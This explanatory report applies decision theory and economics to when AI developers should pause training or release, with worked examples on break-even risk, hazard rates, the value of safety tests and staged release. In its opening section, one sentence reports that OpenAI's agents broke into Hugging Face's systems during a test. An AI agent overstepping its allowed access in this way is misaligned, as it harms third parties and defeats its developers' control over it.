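# When AI Developers Should Pause Training or Release Under Uncertain and Changing Estimates of Risk

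## What is a developer choosing when it considers a pause?

In the autumn of 2026, two of the companies that build the most capable AI models delayed training, citing safety. OpenAI suspended training of its strongest models in September and resumed on 1 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Anthropic moved the start of training for its next model from November to January, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*.

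The developer considered here trains a model, uses it inside the company, sells access to it and then starts on a stronger one. Each round brings revenue and useful technology, but it may also bring some chance of catastrophe, which in this literature usually means human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control over AI. Specialists disagree about how large that chance is, and they keep revising their estimates as new test results arrive. The developer therefore has to decide whether to continue or pause without agreed odds, and decide again whenever new evidence comes in. The mathematics of such choices goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald, who worked out in the 1940s when an investigator should stop sampling and make a decision.

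### What a developer can halt, and for how long

A developer can pause a training run, the use of a model inside the company, or the model's public release. It can also pause one part of training while continuing another. In August 2026, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to deploy. In this stage of training, a model practises tasks and earns rewards for success. OpenAI also kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller training runs went ahead, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*.

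Internal use matters because a model can do damage before any customer uses it. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online host for AI models, during a test. OpenAI then paused the use of frontier models in its research clusters wherever a run could execute code or reach the internet, and cleared the workloads one by one. Anthropic's November measures covered all three activities. The company delayed the training run, paused the general release of new advanced models, and set a 14-day wait before a newly trained model may help to research its successors. The wait addresses a feedback loop in which a model that speeds up AI research brings the next model closer, even if it is never released.

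The effect of a pause also depends on how the developer uses the computing power freed from capability research. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), an economic model of a single AI company, distinguishes two kinds of pause. In one, the company uses all its computing power to serve paying customers. In the other, it moves capability research's share to safety research. Both stop capabilities from advancing, but only the second adds to the knowledge that will make later models less dangerous.

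A developer can continue at full speed, slow down, pause or stop. A pause is a temporary halt with the option to resume, while a stop is permanent or too difficult to reverse. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, the economists Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that each choose a speed at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). A paused firm keeps its capability and can restart at any time. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) excludes pauses, because a firm advances at a fixed speed until it stops and cannot restart.

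A permanent stop needs stronger evidence than a pause, because a developer that stops by mistake gives up everything later models would have brought, rather than just time and whatever ground rivals gain in the meantime. But a long pause may become permanent if the company's investors and engineers leave.

Public statements use the words more loosely. In the essay announcing Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run, chief executive Dario Amodei wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable" (KTVU, *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). He was rejecting a halt to the whole field and arguing for a slower pace. Anthropic's delay is still a pause in the sense used above.

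### Two timing problems, and what "stopping" means in each

A developer with a finished model must decide when to stop testing and either release the model or abandon it. This is the release-timing problem. If a developer plans a series of models, each stronger than the last, it must decide when to end the series, which is called the scaling-stop problem.

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026) begins with the simplest version of the release decision, a choice between launching a superintelligent system at once and never launching it. The paper then lets the launch date vary and divides the time before launch into two phases. Phase 1 lasts until the system is technically ready, and Phase 2 is a deliberate wait between readiness and release.

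Waiting in Phase 2 gives the developer time for safety work, which can make the system less likely to cause a catastrophe, and for tests, which can show how dangerous it is. When the developer can run tests, fixing a launch date in advance is a poor plan because it ignores the results. Bostrom instead uses a policy that specifies whether to launch or keep working, given the safety evidence so far. Under this policy, the developer launches earlier if the system keeps passing tests and later if it keeps failing them.

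Economists study the same problem in a more abstract form. Auster, Che and Mierendorff (2024), in *Prolonged Learning and Hasty Stopping*, ask how long a decision maker should collect information before taking an action she cannot undo. Epstein and Ji (2017), in *Optimal Learning under Robustness and Time-Consistency*, ask a similar question and include a penalty for each unit of time the decision maker spends observing.

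In these papers, "stopping" means that the decision maker quits gathering evidence and acts, and that action may well be to release the model. The "hasty stopping" in the title of Auster and colleagues' paper would describe a company that cut its safety tests short and then either released the model or scrapped it. A theorem that recommends stopping early is therefore not, by itself, an argument for halting AI development.

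In *Racing to Ruin*, a pause has its everyday meaning. A firm that stops makes no further advances but keeps earning from the technology it has already built. Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from developing the technology, not from using it, as if disaster struck when the most advanced firm crossed some unknown threshold. No further danger therefore arises once every firm has stopped.

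Taking longer to "stop" is therefore usually cautious in the release-timing problem, where it means more testing, but less cautious in the scaling-stop problem, where it means continuing to build stronger models. Real companies face both problems together, since each release helps pay for the next model.

### Risk and ambiguity

The odds of an uncertain outcome are sometimes known and sometimes not. In 1961, the American economist Daniel Ellsberg illustrated the difference with two urns. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls. The other holds 100 red and black balls in an unknown mix. A player picks an urn and a colour, draws a ball and wins a dollar if the colour matches.

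Players typically do not mind which colour they bet on in the known urn. Yet they prefer the known urn to the unknown one whether they bet on red or black. No single probability can explain both preferences. A player who prefers the known urn when betting on red must think red has a less than even chance in the unknown urn. Black would then have a better than even chance there, so she should prefer the unknown urn when betting on black, but she still prefers the known one.

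The known urn involves risk, which is uncertainty over outcomes whose probabilities are known or agreed. The unknown urn adds ambiguity, which is uncertainty about the probabilities themselves. Preferring the known urn is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from ordinary risk aversion, such as preferring a sure nine dollars to a 50% chance of twenty.

Theorists dispute whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. On the standard Bayesian view, a rational person holds a single probability for each event, so someone with no reason to favour either colour should treat the two urns alike. Epstein and Ji note that other theorists take Ellsberg's example as a criticism of that view and deny that rationality requires a single probability.

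A prior is a probability held before new evidence arrives. Someone who cannot settle on one prior may hold a set of all the priors she considers reasonable. For the unknown urn, the set might contain every probability of drawing red from 40 to 60 percent. Decision theorists disagree about how to act on such a set.

Evidence changes a prior through Bayes' rule. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

P(H given E) = P(E given H) × P(H) / P(E).

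Suppose the unknown urn holds either 60 red balls or 40, and a player thinks the two cases equally likely. She draws a red ball. The chance of that was 60 percent in the first case and 40 percent in the second, so her probability for the 60-red urn rises from 50 percent to 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.20), or 60 percent. A player who started at 30 percent would move to 39 percent after the same draw. A player whose priors range from 30 to 50 percent can apply the rule to each prior separately, which is called prior-by-prior updating. Her range becomes 39 to 60 percent, which is higher but no narrower than before. Many more draws would narrow it.

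The chance that an advanced AI model causes a catastrophe looks much more like the unknown urn, since nobody has a record of past launches of such models from which to count failures. But unlike Ellsberg's players, the developer can gather information before betting. Epstein and Ji add this option to the urn problem, which makes it a simple version of the decision about when to release a model. Their player can put off the bet and watch a noisy signal of the share of red balls, at a cost that grows with the wait.

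### Hazard rates, and two sources of danger

A single probability of catastrophe does not specify the period of risk. Models of pausing therefore often use a hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that a catastrophe happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Unlike probabilities, hazards can be added over time. Gan gives the example of a constant hazard of 0.01 a month, which accumulates to 0.12 over a year. The probability of a catastrophe within that year is 1 − e^(−0.12), or about 11 percent. This is slightly below 12 percent because a catastrophe in a later month requires that none has happened earlier. Over ten years, the hazard accumulates to 1.2 and the probability is about 70 percent.

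Danger can come from a technology's current state or from advancing it. Bostrom drew this distinction in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, and *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) illustrates it with two examples. Asteroids are a state risk, which builds up for as long as humanity remains exposed. Creating the first superintelligent system is a step risk, which comes all at once. In Gan's version, state hazard is the danger from having a model of a given capability in the world, and it builds up month by month. Step hazard is the danger from advancing to a stronger model whose properties nobody yet knows, and it depends on how far capability advances, not how fast.

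The type of hazard makes a large difference to what a pause achieves. If a company takes two years to make an advance it could have made in one, it faces the same step hazard and an extra year of state hazard, unless it uses the time to make its models safer. A pause removes step hazard while it lasts, but the models already in use remain as dangerous as they were. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, an AI model whose capability is ahead of safety research continues to pose a danger during a pause until the research catches up. *Racing to Ruin* includes only step hazard, so a pause works immediately. Applying one paper's conclusions to the other's setting requires an argument about whether the danger comes from making new advances or from the models already in use.

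State risk can also come from outside AI. *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* (Binder, 2021) treats it as the background danger from bioweapons, nuclear war and other threats, against which a safe superintelligent system would offer protection. Waiting lowers the one-off risk of deployment but prolongs humanity's exposure to those threats. A company can reduce Gan's state hazard by withdrawing a model or making it safer, but it can do little about Binder's except release a system that works.

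### A running example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and must decide whether to release it, abandon it, or pause for a year before choosing between the two. For illustration, a safe release is worth 100, a catastrophe is worth −1,000, and abandoning the model is worth 0. Pausing for a year subtracts 10, whatever the developer does afterwards.

The model is one of two types, and the developer cannot tell which. If it is "safer", release carries a 1 percent chance of catastrophe and is worth 0.99 × 100 − 0.01 × 1,000 = 89 on average. If it is "dangerous", the chance is 20 percent and release is worth 0.80 × 100 − 0.20 × 1,000 = −120.

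| Type of model | Chance of catastrophe on release | Release now | Pause a year, then release unchanged | Abandon now | Pause a year, then abandon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safer | 1% | 89 | 79 | 0 | −10 |
| Dangerous | 20% | −120 | −130 | 0 | −10 |

The developer does not know whether its model is dangerous, and its single best guess is a 30 percent chance that it is. With full knowledge, it could easily decide to release the safer model or abandon the dangerous one, and it would never need to accept the losses from a pause.

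Pausing for a year and then releasing the same model regardless is always worse than releasing it now, by exactly the 10 lost to the delay. A pause can be worthwhile only if safety work lowers the chance of catastrophe or tests help to reveal the type.

The example treats the 1 percent and the 20 percent as known, so they are matters of risk. The 30 percent is ambiguous, because another expert with the same test results might put it far lower or far higher, and the developer may have no good reason to dismiss her estimate.

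Two simplifying assumptions favour waiting: all the danger arrives at release, so the model does no harm in the laboratory, and the outside world grows no more dangerous in the meantime. The loss assigned to a catastrophe is also a judgement. It is set at 1,000, ten times the value of a safe release. Anyone who thinks human extinction is worse than that would set it higher, which would lower the value of releasing either type.

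## When is a pause worth its cost if the probabilities are known?

Suppose for now that the developer trusts its best guess, a 30 percent chance that its model is dangerous. The standard advice is then to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the average value of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.

### The break-even probability

Let B be the value of a safe release, L the loss in a catastrophe and p the probability of catastrophe. Release has an expected value of

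(1 − p) × B − p × L = B − p × (B + L).

Abandoning the model is worth 0, so the two options have equal expected value at the break-even probability, p = B / (B + L). B appears in the denominator because in a catastrophe the developer loses the benefit of a safe release as well as incurring the loss L. In the running example, the break-even probability is 100/1,100, or about 9.1 percent.

The developer's best guess implies that the probability of catastrophe is 0.70 × 1 percent + 0.30 × 20 percent, or 6.7 percent. The expected value of release is therefore 100 − 0.067 × 1,100 = 26.3. If the only alternative were to abandon the model, the developer should release it despite that risk.

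That advice depends heavily on L. If a catastrophe were ten times worse, the break-even probability would fall to just under 1 percent, and the developer should abandon even a model it knew to be the safer type.

The calculation also covers only one release. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, Häggström (2025) discusses the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who would accept a 2 percent risk of extinction from continued AI development. Häggström warns against allowing each new model its own 2 percent, because after a few dozen releases humanity would more likely be extinct than alive. At 9.1 percent each, it would reach that point after eight releases. A developer that plans further models should therefore include in L the value of the later releases that a catastrophe would prevent. This lowers the break-even probability for the current release.

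### Two ways a pause can pay

A pause is worth its cost only if it makes the model safer or brings useful information. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) include both effects in an economic model of a firm scaling up a technology that may be harmful. The firm learns more about the danger over time. A harmful technology may also become safe as researchers find remedies and governments write rules, though this is harder once the firm has scaled up.

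Waiting for test results helps a developer only if some result could change whether it releases the model. The value of information requires a separate calculation, so the analysis here assumes that the year brings only safety work.

Each percentage point of risk lowers the value of release by 11. A pause that costs 10 is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the risk by at least about 0.9 percentage points, from 6.7 to 5.8 percent. If the safety work helps only with the dangerous type, it must cut that type's risk from 20 percent to about 17, because there is only a 30 percent chance that the developer has such a model.

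A model that starts above the break-even probability needs a larger improvement to justify a pause. A developer that knew its model was dangerous would abandon it, so a pause would have to leave the developer better off than abandoning the model at once. The probability would have to fall below 90/1,100, or 8.2 percent, a cut of nearly 12 percentage points. A modest safety gain can therefore justify delaying a release that would otherwise go ahead, but not pausing to improve a model that the developer would otherwise scrap.

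### The value of one more month

The developer can repeat this calculation every month. Another month of waiting is worthwhile if, to a close approximation,

(fall in p) × (B + L) > h × (V + L) + d.

Here h is the chance that a catastrophe that an immediate release would have prevented happens during the month's wait, V is the expected value of release, and d is the benefit lost by waiting a month. We multiply h by V + L because a catastrophe during the wait causes the loss L and also rules out the release, so V is lost too.

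In the running example, h is zero and d is 10/12, or about 0.83. Waiting is worthwhile if p falls by at least 0.08 percentage points a month. If each month of waiting carried a 0.1 percent chance of catastrophe, p would have to fall by about 0.17 points a month.

State hazard enters this condition through h, while step hazard is part of p. A delay adds no step hazard, so of the two, only state hazard can weaken the case for slowing down. It does so only if moving ahead would reduce it. If the new model left the old danger in place, the world would face that danger with or without a delay. If the new model brought a larger state hazard of its own, a delay would postpone that hazard too.

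*A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk* considers a case where moving ahead does help, since a safe superintelligent system would protect humanity from other threats. Bostrom summarises its rule as launching when the proportional rate of safety improvement falls to the level of the background hazard from those threats. For example, if the chance of a safe launch is 80 percent and the background hazard is 0.1 percent a year, waiting is worthwhile as long as each year adds more than 0.08 percentage points to that chance. Binder found that accepting a risk of a few percent could easily be rational for humanity, and that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept even higher risks.

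*Existential Risk and Growth*, by the economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner, extends the idea of state hazard to a whole economy. As Growiec and Prettner (2026) describe the model in *The Economics of p(doom)*, the hazard rate rises with consumption and falls with the share of output that society sets aside for safety. Humanity can avoid extinction in the model only if that share approaches 100 percent quickly enough.

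In an earlier paper with the same title, Aschenbrenner suggested that the world may be in a "time of perils", able to build dangerous technology but too poor to spend heavily on protection. Faster growth could shorten this period and improve the odds of long-run survival, even if it raised the risk in the near term. The argument depends on richer societies spending more on safety, and Growiec and Prettner note that a failure to coordinate could prevent this. It also gives little reason to hurry if most of the danger comes from the technological advances themselves.

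### How large is the loss?

The running example assumes a catastrophe is ten times as bad as a safe release is good. Economists have tried to derive the ratio from how people value money and survival.

Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how long society should run an AI that raises consumption by 10 percent a year but carries a constant yearly risk of extinction. He values a year of life in the United States at about $250,000, or six times average annual consumption. Society should continue as long as

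yearly risk of extinction × value of a year of life < growth rate,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. If the yearly risk is 1 percent, the left side starts at 6 percent and society should continue. If the risk is 2 percent, the left side is 12 percent and society should stop at once. Jones chose both risks only for illustration, but few experts could confidently tell them apart.

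As people grow richer, an extra dollar adds less to their well-being, and they have more to lose by dying. How fast this happens depends on the curvature of utility, which economists measure with a coefficient of risk aversion. A coefficient of 1, called log utility, means that every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being. The table gives Jones's results for a yearly risk of 1 percent.

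| Risk aversion | Society runs the AI for | Rise in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (log utility) | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

The sharp drop between the first two rows occurs because well-being has a ceiling when the coefficient is above 1. With a coefficient of 2, present well-being is 6 and the ceiling is 7 in Jones's figures. Even unlimited wealth would add only 1, while losing the gamble would take away all 6, so the break-even probability for a single gamble is one in seven, or about 14 percent.

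The result changes if AI also cures diseases and lowers death rates. The benefit and the loss are then both measured in lives, and the benefit does not shrink as people grow richer. Jones finds that society may in that case accept large risks even with a high coefficient of relative risk aversion.

His model has no option to pause for safety work. Houlden (2024) added one in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'*. In August 2025, Houlden corrected an error in the code, and the new results include cases in which some pause is best.

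Growiec and Prettner reach far more cautious conclusions. They compare a world growing at 1.75 percent a year with one in which AI does all valuable work and growth reaches 30 percent. In their preferred case, with risk aversion of 1.5 and a discount rate of 3 percent, a planner maximizing everyone's welfare would accept at most a 0.28 percent chance of immediate extinction. Under log utility, the limit is 45 percent.

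The acceptable risk of 0.28 percent comes partly from how they value life. They set well-being to zero at bare subsistence, and their results imply that consumption today is about 47,000 times that level. Well-being is then so close to its maximum that a year of life is worth more than 400 years of consumption, compared with six in Jones's model. With Jones's value of life and everything else unchanged, the acceptable risk would be about 16 percent. The case for extreme caution therefore needs a better justification for their value of life than an estimate of risk aversion.

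Growiec and Prettner also calculate how much consumption the planner would give up permanently to make AI safe. Under log utility, the planner would give up 87.5 percent to remove a 10 percent chance of immediate extinction. That is less extreme than it sounds. People would be left with one-eighth of their consumption, but with growth of 30 percent a year, this would put them only about seven years behind. The planner would prefer a seven-year pause to this permanent cut if the pause removed the same risk.

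### The deaths that a delay fails to prevent

Bostrom calculates much higher acceptable risks because he counts years of life for people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, and a superintelligent system might be able to cure ageing. He assumes that people have an average of 40 years left without such a system and 1,400 with it, the average if everyone kept the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old. Launching would add 1,360 years if it succeeded and lose 40 if it failed, so the break-even probability of failure is 1,360/1,400, or about 97 percent. If the system added only 20 years, the break-even probability would be 33 percent.

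The 97 percent applies to a choice between launching now and never launching. It is a poor guide to whether a developer should pause, because the acceptable risk falls steeply once waiting can make the system safer. In Bostrom's simplest timing model, the best moment to launch comes when

p = (m₀ − m₁) / (m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after a successful launch (1/1,400), and r is the rate at which safety work shrinks p. If safety work halves the risk each year, the developer should wait until p has fallen to about 3.4 percent.

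For a system that starts with a 20 percent risk, the formula gives these waits:

| Yearly reduction in risk | Best wait |
|---|---|
| 1% | None |
| 10% | 8 months |
| 50% | 2.6 years |
| 90% | 1.3 years |

Waiting achieves little if safety research progresses very slowly, and a long wait is unnecessary if it progresses very fast. Bostrom expects this research to move fastest just after the system is ready, when researchers can study it and use it to help them. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to reach that point quickly and then pause for some months or a few years.

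His death rate probably makes these waits too short. A constant rate of 1/40 means that 2.5 percent of people die each year, but 170,000 deaths a day come to about 62 million a year, or 0.8 percent of eight billion people. Deaths during a short delay are about three times as high in the model as in reality. With the actual rate, the wait of 2.6 years becomes about 4.3 years.

### Do future generations settle the matter?

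A common objection to all these calculations is that the answer depends on whether people not yet born count. In Häggström's example, a one in a million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths. By one of Bostrom's estimates, 10 million billion people could live on Earth in the future, and including them raises the figure to 10 billion.

In Jones's model, however, population size and the discount rate cancel out. Each future person would share in both the gains from AI and the loss from extinction, so adding more people does not change the balance. This reasoning holds for a permanent stop, which would deprive every later generation of the technology, but not for a pause, because later generations would still receive the technology but would lose everything through extinction.

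In the running example, suppose that counting future people multiplies both B and L by 100 but leaves the cost of a one-year delay at 10. The break-even probability is still 9.1 percent, but the cut in risk needed to justify the pause falls from 0.9 percentage points to 0.009. Bostrom argued in 2003 that, when future people are counted, very long delays could be worthwhile if they made extinction less likely. He left future people out of his 2026 paper, but acknowledged in the preface that an overall judgement would have to consider other factors.

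Giving weight to future generations does not always favour waiting, because a catastrophe during the delay would affect them too. As that weight grows, the delay in AI's benefits matters less, and the decision depends increasingly on whether waiting removes more risk than it adds.

Häggström considers it impractical to bring in future generations, since AI could kill the people alive today. A rough count of lives supports him. A one-year pause that cut the risk of extinction by more than 0.8 percentage points would, on average, save more lives than it lost, even if a launch would immediately prevent all 62 million deaths a year.

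## How much is it worth to wait for better information?

If a pause brings test results instead of safety work, its benefit is the value of information. This is the gain in expected payoff from learning something before choosing, not counting what is given up to learn it.

### What a safety test is worth

Suppose a year of testing would reveal for certain which type of model the developer has. The developer would release a safer model, worth 89, and abandon a dangerous one, worth 0. Before seeing the result, it can therefore expect

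0.70 × 89 + 0.30 × 0 = 62.3.

Releasing the model without the test is worth 26.3. The information from the test adds 36, all of it from the 30 percent of cases in which the developer would otherwise release a dangerous model and lose 120 on average. Delaying release by a year loses 10, so pausing leaves the developer 26 better off.

Real tests make mistakes. Suppose the test flags a dangerous model 80 percent of the time and a safer one 10 percent of the time. By Bayes' rule, a flag raises the probability that the model is dangerous from 30 to 77 percent, and a clean result lowers it to 9 percent. Release is worth more than abandoning the model as long as that probability is below 89/209, or about 43 percent. The developer should therefore release the model only if the result is clean, which gives an expected payoff of

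0.63 × 89 − 0.06 × 120 = 48.9.

Here 0.63 is the chance that the model is safer and passes, and 0.06 is the chance that it is dangerous and passes. The test gains 28.8 by catching dangerous models and loses 6.2 by rejecting safer ones, so it is worth about 22.6. The overall chance of catastrophe falls from 6.7 to 1.8 percent, even though neither type of model has become safer.

A test is worth nothing if no result would change the decision. Suppose a poor test flags 30 percent of dangerous models and 20 percent of safer ones. A flag raises the probability of danger from 30 to 39 percent, but the developer should still release the model. A flag would change the decision in this example only if it were at least 1.73 times as likely for a dangerous model as for a safer one.

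| Flags a dangerous model | Flags a safer model | Value of the information | Gain after a year's pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0% | 36.0 | 26.0 |
| 80% | 10% | 22.6 | 12.6 |
| 50% | 10% | 11.8 | 1.8 |
| 30% | 20% | 0 | −10.0 |

The value of waiting also depends on what the developer believed beforehand. A perfect test justifies the year's pause if the developer initially put the probability of danger between 8 and 89 percent. With the 80 percent test, the range narrows to 18 to 67 percent. Outside that range, the developer is already so confident that the test would seldom improve its decision.

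These figures compare testing with learning nothing, but a developer can usually learn something without pausing. If a test lasting a few days caught half of dangerous models, as in the third row, the developer could expect 38.1 with almost no delay. Waiting a year for the 80 percent test would then add only 10.8, barely more than the loss from a year's delay.

Free information never lowers the expected payoff of a developer with a single prior, because the developer can always ignore it. This guarantee can fail for a developer that holds a set of priors.

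### Keeping a choice open

Economists first studied the value of waiting before an irreversible act in the context of environmental policy. *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher, 1974) considers a planner who can develop a wild area now or wait and decide later, when she will know more about its value. If she waits, she can still develop the area, but once she develops it she cannot undo the decision.

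A planner who compares only the benefits and costs she expects today will develop the area too readily, because she ignores the chance of learning later that she should have preserved it. Preservation has an extra value, now called quasi-option value, because it leaves the later choice open. This value exists even if the planner does not mind risk. Claude Henry independently reached the same conclusion in *Investment Decisions Under Uncertainty* (1974) and called it the irreversibility effect.

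In the running example, if the developer had to decide today what to do after a one-year pause, it would choose release, which is worth 16.3 after subtracting the loss from the delay. If it can see the result of the 80 percent test before deciding, the pause is worth 38.9. The difference, 22.6, is the option value. It equals the value of the information because being able to choose later has no value if the developer learns nothing in the meantime.

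Option value can also be a reason not to stop permanently. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 60 percent chance that its model is dangerous. If it had to choose immediately, it should abandon the model, because releasing it would be worth −36.4. But pausing to run the 80 percent test would be worth 7.6 after costs, because the model might still prove to be the safer type. If the developer deleted the model and dismissed its engineers, it would lose the chance to release a model that turned out to be safer.

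When the decision is how much of something to do, expecting to learn more does not always justify greater caution now. *Scientific Progress and Irreversibility* (Christian Gollier, Bruno Jullien and Nicolas Treich, 2000) models a society that chooses how much to consume of something that may prove harmful later, while scientists learn about the harm in the meantime.

The prospect of better science has two opposing effects on how much risk society should take today. Society will be able to respond more effectively to bad news, which justifies taking more risk now. But its future estimates will also vary more, which gives people a reason to be cautious, much as they save more when their future income is uncertain. Economists call the strength of this motive prudence. Gollier, Jullien and Treich found that better information justifies more caution only if prudence is more than twice as strong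 as risk aversion.

With the utility functions that Jones used, the prospect of better science justifies taking less risk today only if the coefficient of risk aversion is below 1. Under log utility, where the coefficient is 1, the prospect has no net effect. At 1.5, the value that Growiec and Prettner prefer, it would justify taking more risk today. If society cannot undo its earlier choices, the irreversibility effect favors caution, so the overall answer is unclear for coefficients above 1. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for a single release that nobody can reverse than for a gradual expansion that a developer can adjust as it learns.

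### Learning by waiting and learning by use

All these calculations assume that a developer can learn by waiting. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has argued in an interview that the only way to address AI's risks properly is to "ship product and learn" (quoted in Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026, *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*). If he is right, a pause delays what developers would learn about the risks as well as the risks themselves.

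Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, assume that harms become clear with time, even if few people use the technology. In their numerical example, the old technology improves by 2 percent a year and the new one improves faster. There is a 20 percent chance that the new technology will turn out to have many harmful uses, which they call a disaster. If a disaster is coming, it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using the new technology at that point cannot switch back to the old one, and they suffer the damage permanently.

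Each year without a disaster makes one less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that a disaster will ever come falls from 20 percent to 8.4 percent after 20 years and 3.3 percent after 40. A sector should adopt the new technology when

extra output this year > μ × λ × η × loss from being unable to switch back,

where μ is the current probability that a disaster is coming, λ is the yearly chance that it arrives if so, and η is the chance that the sector cannot switch back. At the start, the three multiply to 0.5 percent. The loss includes all future damage as well as the output that the old technology would have produced.

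Acemoglu and Lensman find that the new technology should spread gradually, starting with the sectors where it could do the least damage. Full adoption takes about 40 years if the technology improves by 2.6 percent a year and almost 60 years if it improves by 3.8 percent, because its potential damage grows along with its capabilities. However, their formula implies that the first sectors should adopt the faster-improving technology sooner, after about nine years rather than 18.

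The size of this effect depends heavily on the discount rate, which Acemoglu and Lensman set at 4 percent. At that rate, a permanent loss that starts at 1 a year has a present value of 71 if it grows by 2.6 percent a year and 500 if it grows by 3.8 percent. They therefore find slower adoption partly because they chose a growth rate so close to the discount rate. This result also requires damages larger than the technology's benefits. In sectors with smaller damages, they find that faster improvement justifies faster adoption.

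*How learning about harms impacts the optimal rate of artificial intelligence adoption* (Gans, 2025) assumes that society discovers a harm only by using the technology, and that wider use makes discovery more likely. If society adopts a harmful technology at 40 percent of full scale in the first of the model's two periods, it has a 40 percent chance of learning about the harm before the second.

Suppose full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, a harmful technology also does damage of 5, and the second period counts for 0.9 as much as the first. Without any chance to learn, society should adopt the technology only if the probability of harm is below 20 percent. If it can learn through use and then withdraw the technology, the limit rises to

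(1 + 0.9) × 1 / (5 + 0.9 × 1) = 32 percent.

At a 30 percent probability of harm, for example, society expects to lose 0.5 in the first period. It should accept this loss because full adoption shows whether the technology is harmful, and the chance to use a safe technology in the second period is worth 0.63.

The best plan changes if society cannot withdraw the technology. The table uses Gans's payoffs and the same example to show the best scale of adoption in the first period. For learning by waiting, which he calls "lab learning", it assumes that laboratory work would reveal a harm 80 percent of the time.

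| Probability of harm | No learning | Learning by use, reversible | Learning by use, irreversible | Learning by waiting, irreversible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Full | Full | Full | Full |
| 15% | Full | Full | 73% | None |
| 22% | None | Full | 44% | None |
| 30% | None | Full | None | None |

(Some formulas in the 2024 manuscript do not match its payoffs, so these figures come from the payoffs directly.)

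At 15 percent, society should wait if laboratory tests can reveal the harm, but should adopt the technology at 73 percent of full scale if only use can reveal it. This difference explains why Acemoglu and Lensman recommend a slower pace than Gans. Going slowly loses some output in both models, but it loses information only in Gans's. Acemoglu and Lensman defend their assumption by arguing that people can recognise many misuses before a technology is widespread. They acknowledge that early adoption might help society learn, but leave that possibility to future work.

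The more realistic assumption may depend on the kind of harm. Gans argues that laboratory tests work well when laboratory conditions resemble those outside, as with building materials or medicines. They work less well when the harm depends on how large numbers of people respond. A social media algorithm might look harmless in a short trial but still change behaviour once millions of people use it.

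Some information may require both scale and time. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo model a firm that can learn from both, and new evidence can change the meaning of earlier results. A side effect might appear only after many people have used a technology for several years. A firm that expands quickly would then be operating at a large scale before it could interpret its results from a smaller one.

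### Why catastrophes are different

Gans is mainly concerned with harms such as job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which society can survive and respond to. Learning through use is much less attractive if the first clear sign of danger could be the catastrophe itself, because there may be nobody left to apply the lesson.

A release that goes well also gives little evidence that the model is safe. In the running example, a dangerous model causes no catastrophe 80 percent of the time, so an uneventful release lowers the probability that the model is dangerous only from 30 to 26 percent. A clean result on the 80 percent test lowers it to 9 percent. The release itself carries a 6.7 percent chance of catastrophe.

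If the developer released a series of models all of the same type, five uneventful releases would lower the probability to 13 percent. But a dangerous series would have a one in three chance of getting through five releases without incident.

*Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) warns that when harms are rare and extreme, each period without a disaster can make a developer a little more confident. The developer may become just confident enough to continue, even though society, with the same evidence, would prefer to stop. The paper recommends letting firms experiment freely up to a limit that changes only when the regulator's own beliefs change.

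Using the model can still reveal warning signs, such as smaller accidents or attempted misuse. The case for learning through use then depends on whether those signs appear early enough for the developer to act on them.

### Releasing to a few users first

A developer can give a model to a small group first to try to learn from its use while limiting the harm. In *The Right Way to Regulate AI*, Gans (2024) recommends small-scale experiments instead of a pause, while it is still possible to limit the damage. This matches the irreversible case in his model, where partial adoption is often best.

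Guerreiro and colleagues ask when a company would choose to run such a test without a regulator prompting it. Their model has one developer and two periods. The developer first sells to some or all households, then decides whether to sell to everyone or withdraw the product. A larger first group is more likely to produce useful information.

The developer tests only if the expected harm to itself from one more user exceeds the price that user pays, whereas society would count the harm to everyone. Suppose the product sells for $10, there are 1,000 households, and the developer suffers as much harm as any one of them. The developer will release the product to everyone unless each extra user causes the developer more than $10 of expected harm. Society would prefer a limited test once each extra user causes every household about one cent of expected harm, which adds up to about $10 across all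 the households.

Between those two levels, the developer skips a test that society would want. A developer that bears none of the outside harm never tests a product it can sell at a profit. Real companies also risk lawsuits and damage to their reputations, so the gap may be smaller in practice.

Even when the developer does test, it tests on too many people. It ignores most of the harm the test may cause, and Guerreiro and colleagues assume that it is also more optimistic than society about the danger. If the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, a developer that thinks testing is twice as worthwhile as society does will test on four times as many people. Guerreiro and colleagues therefore recommend that a regulator cap the size of the test and use the results to decide whether to allow a full release.

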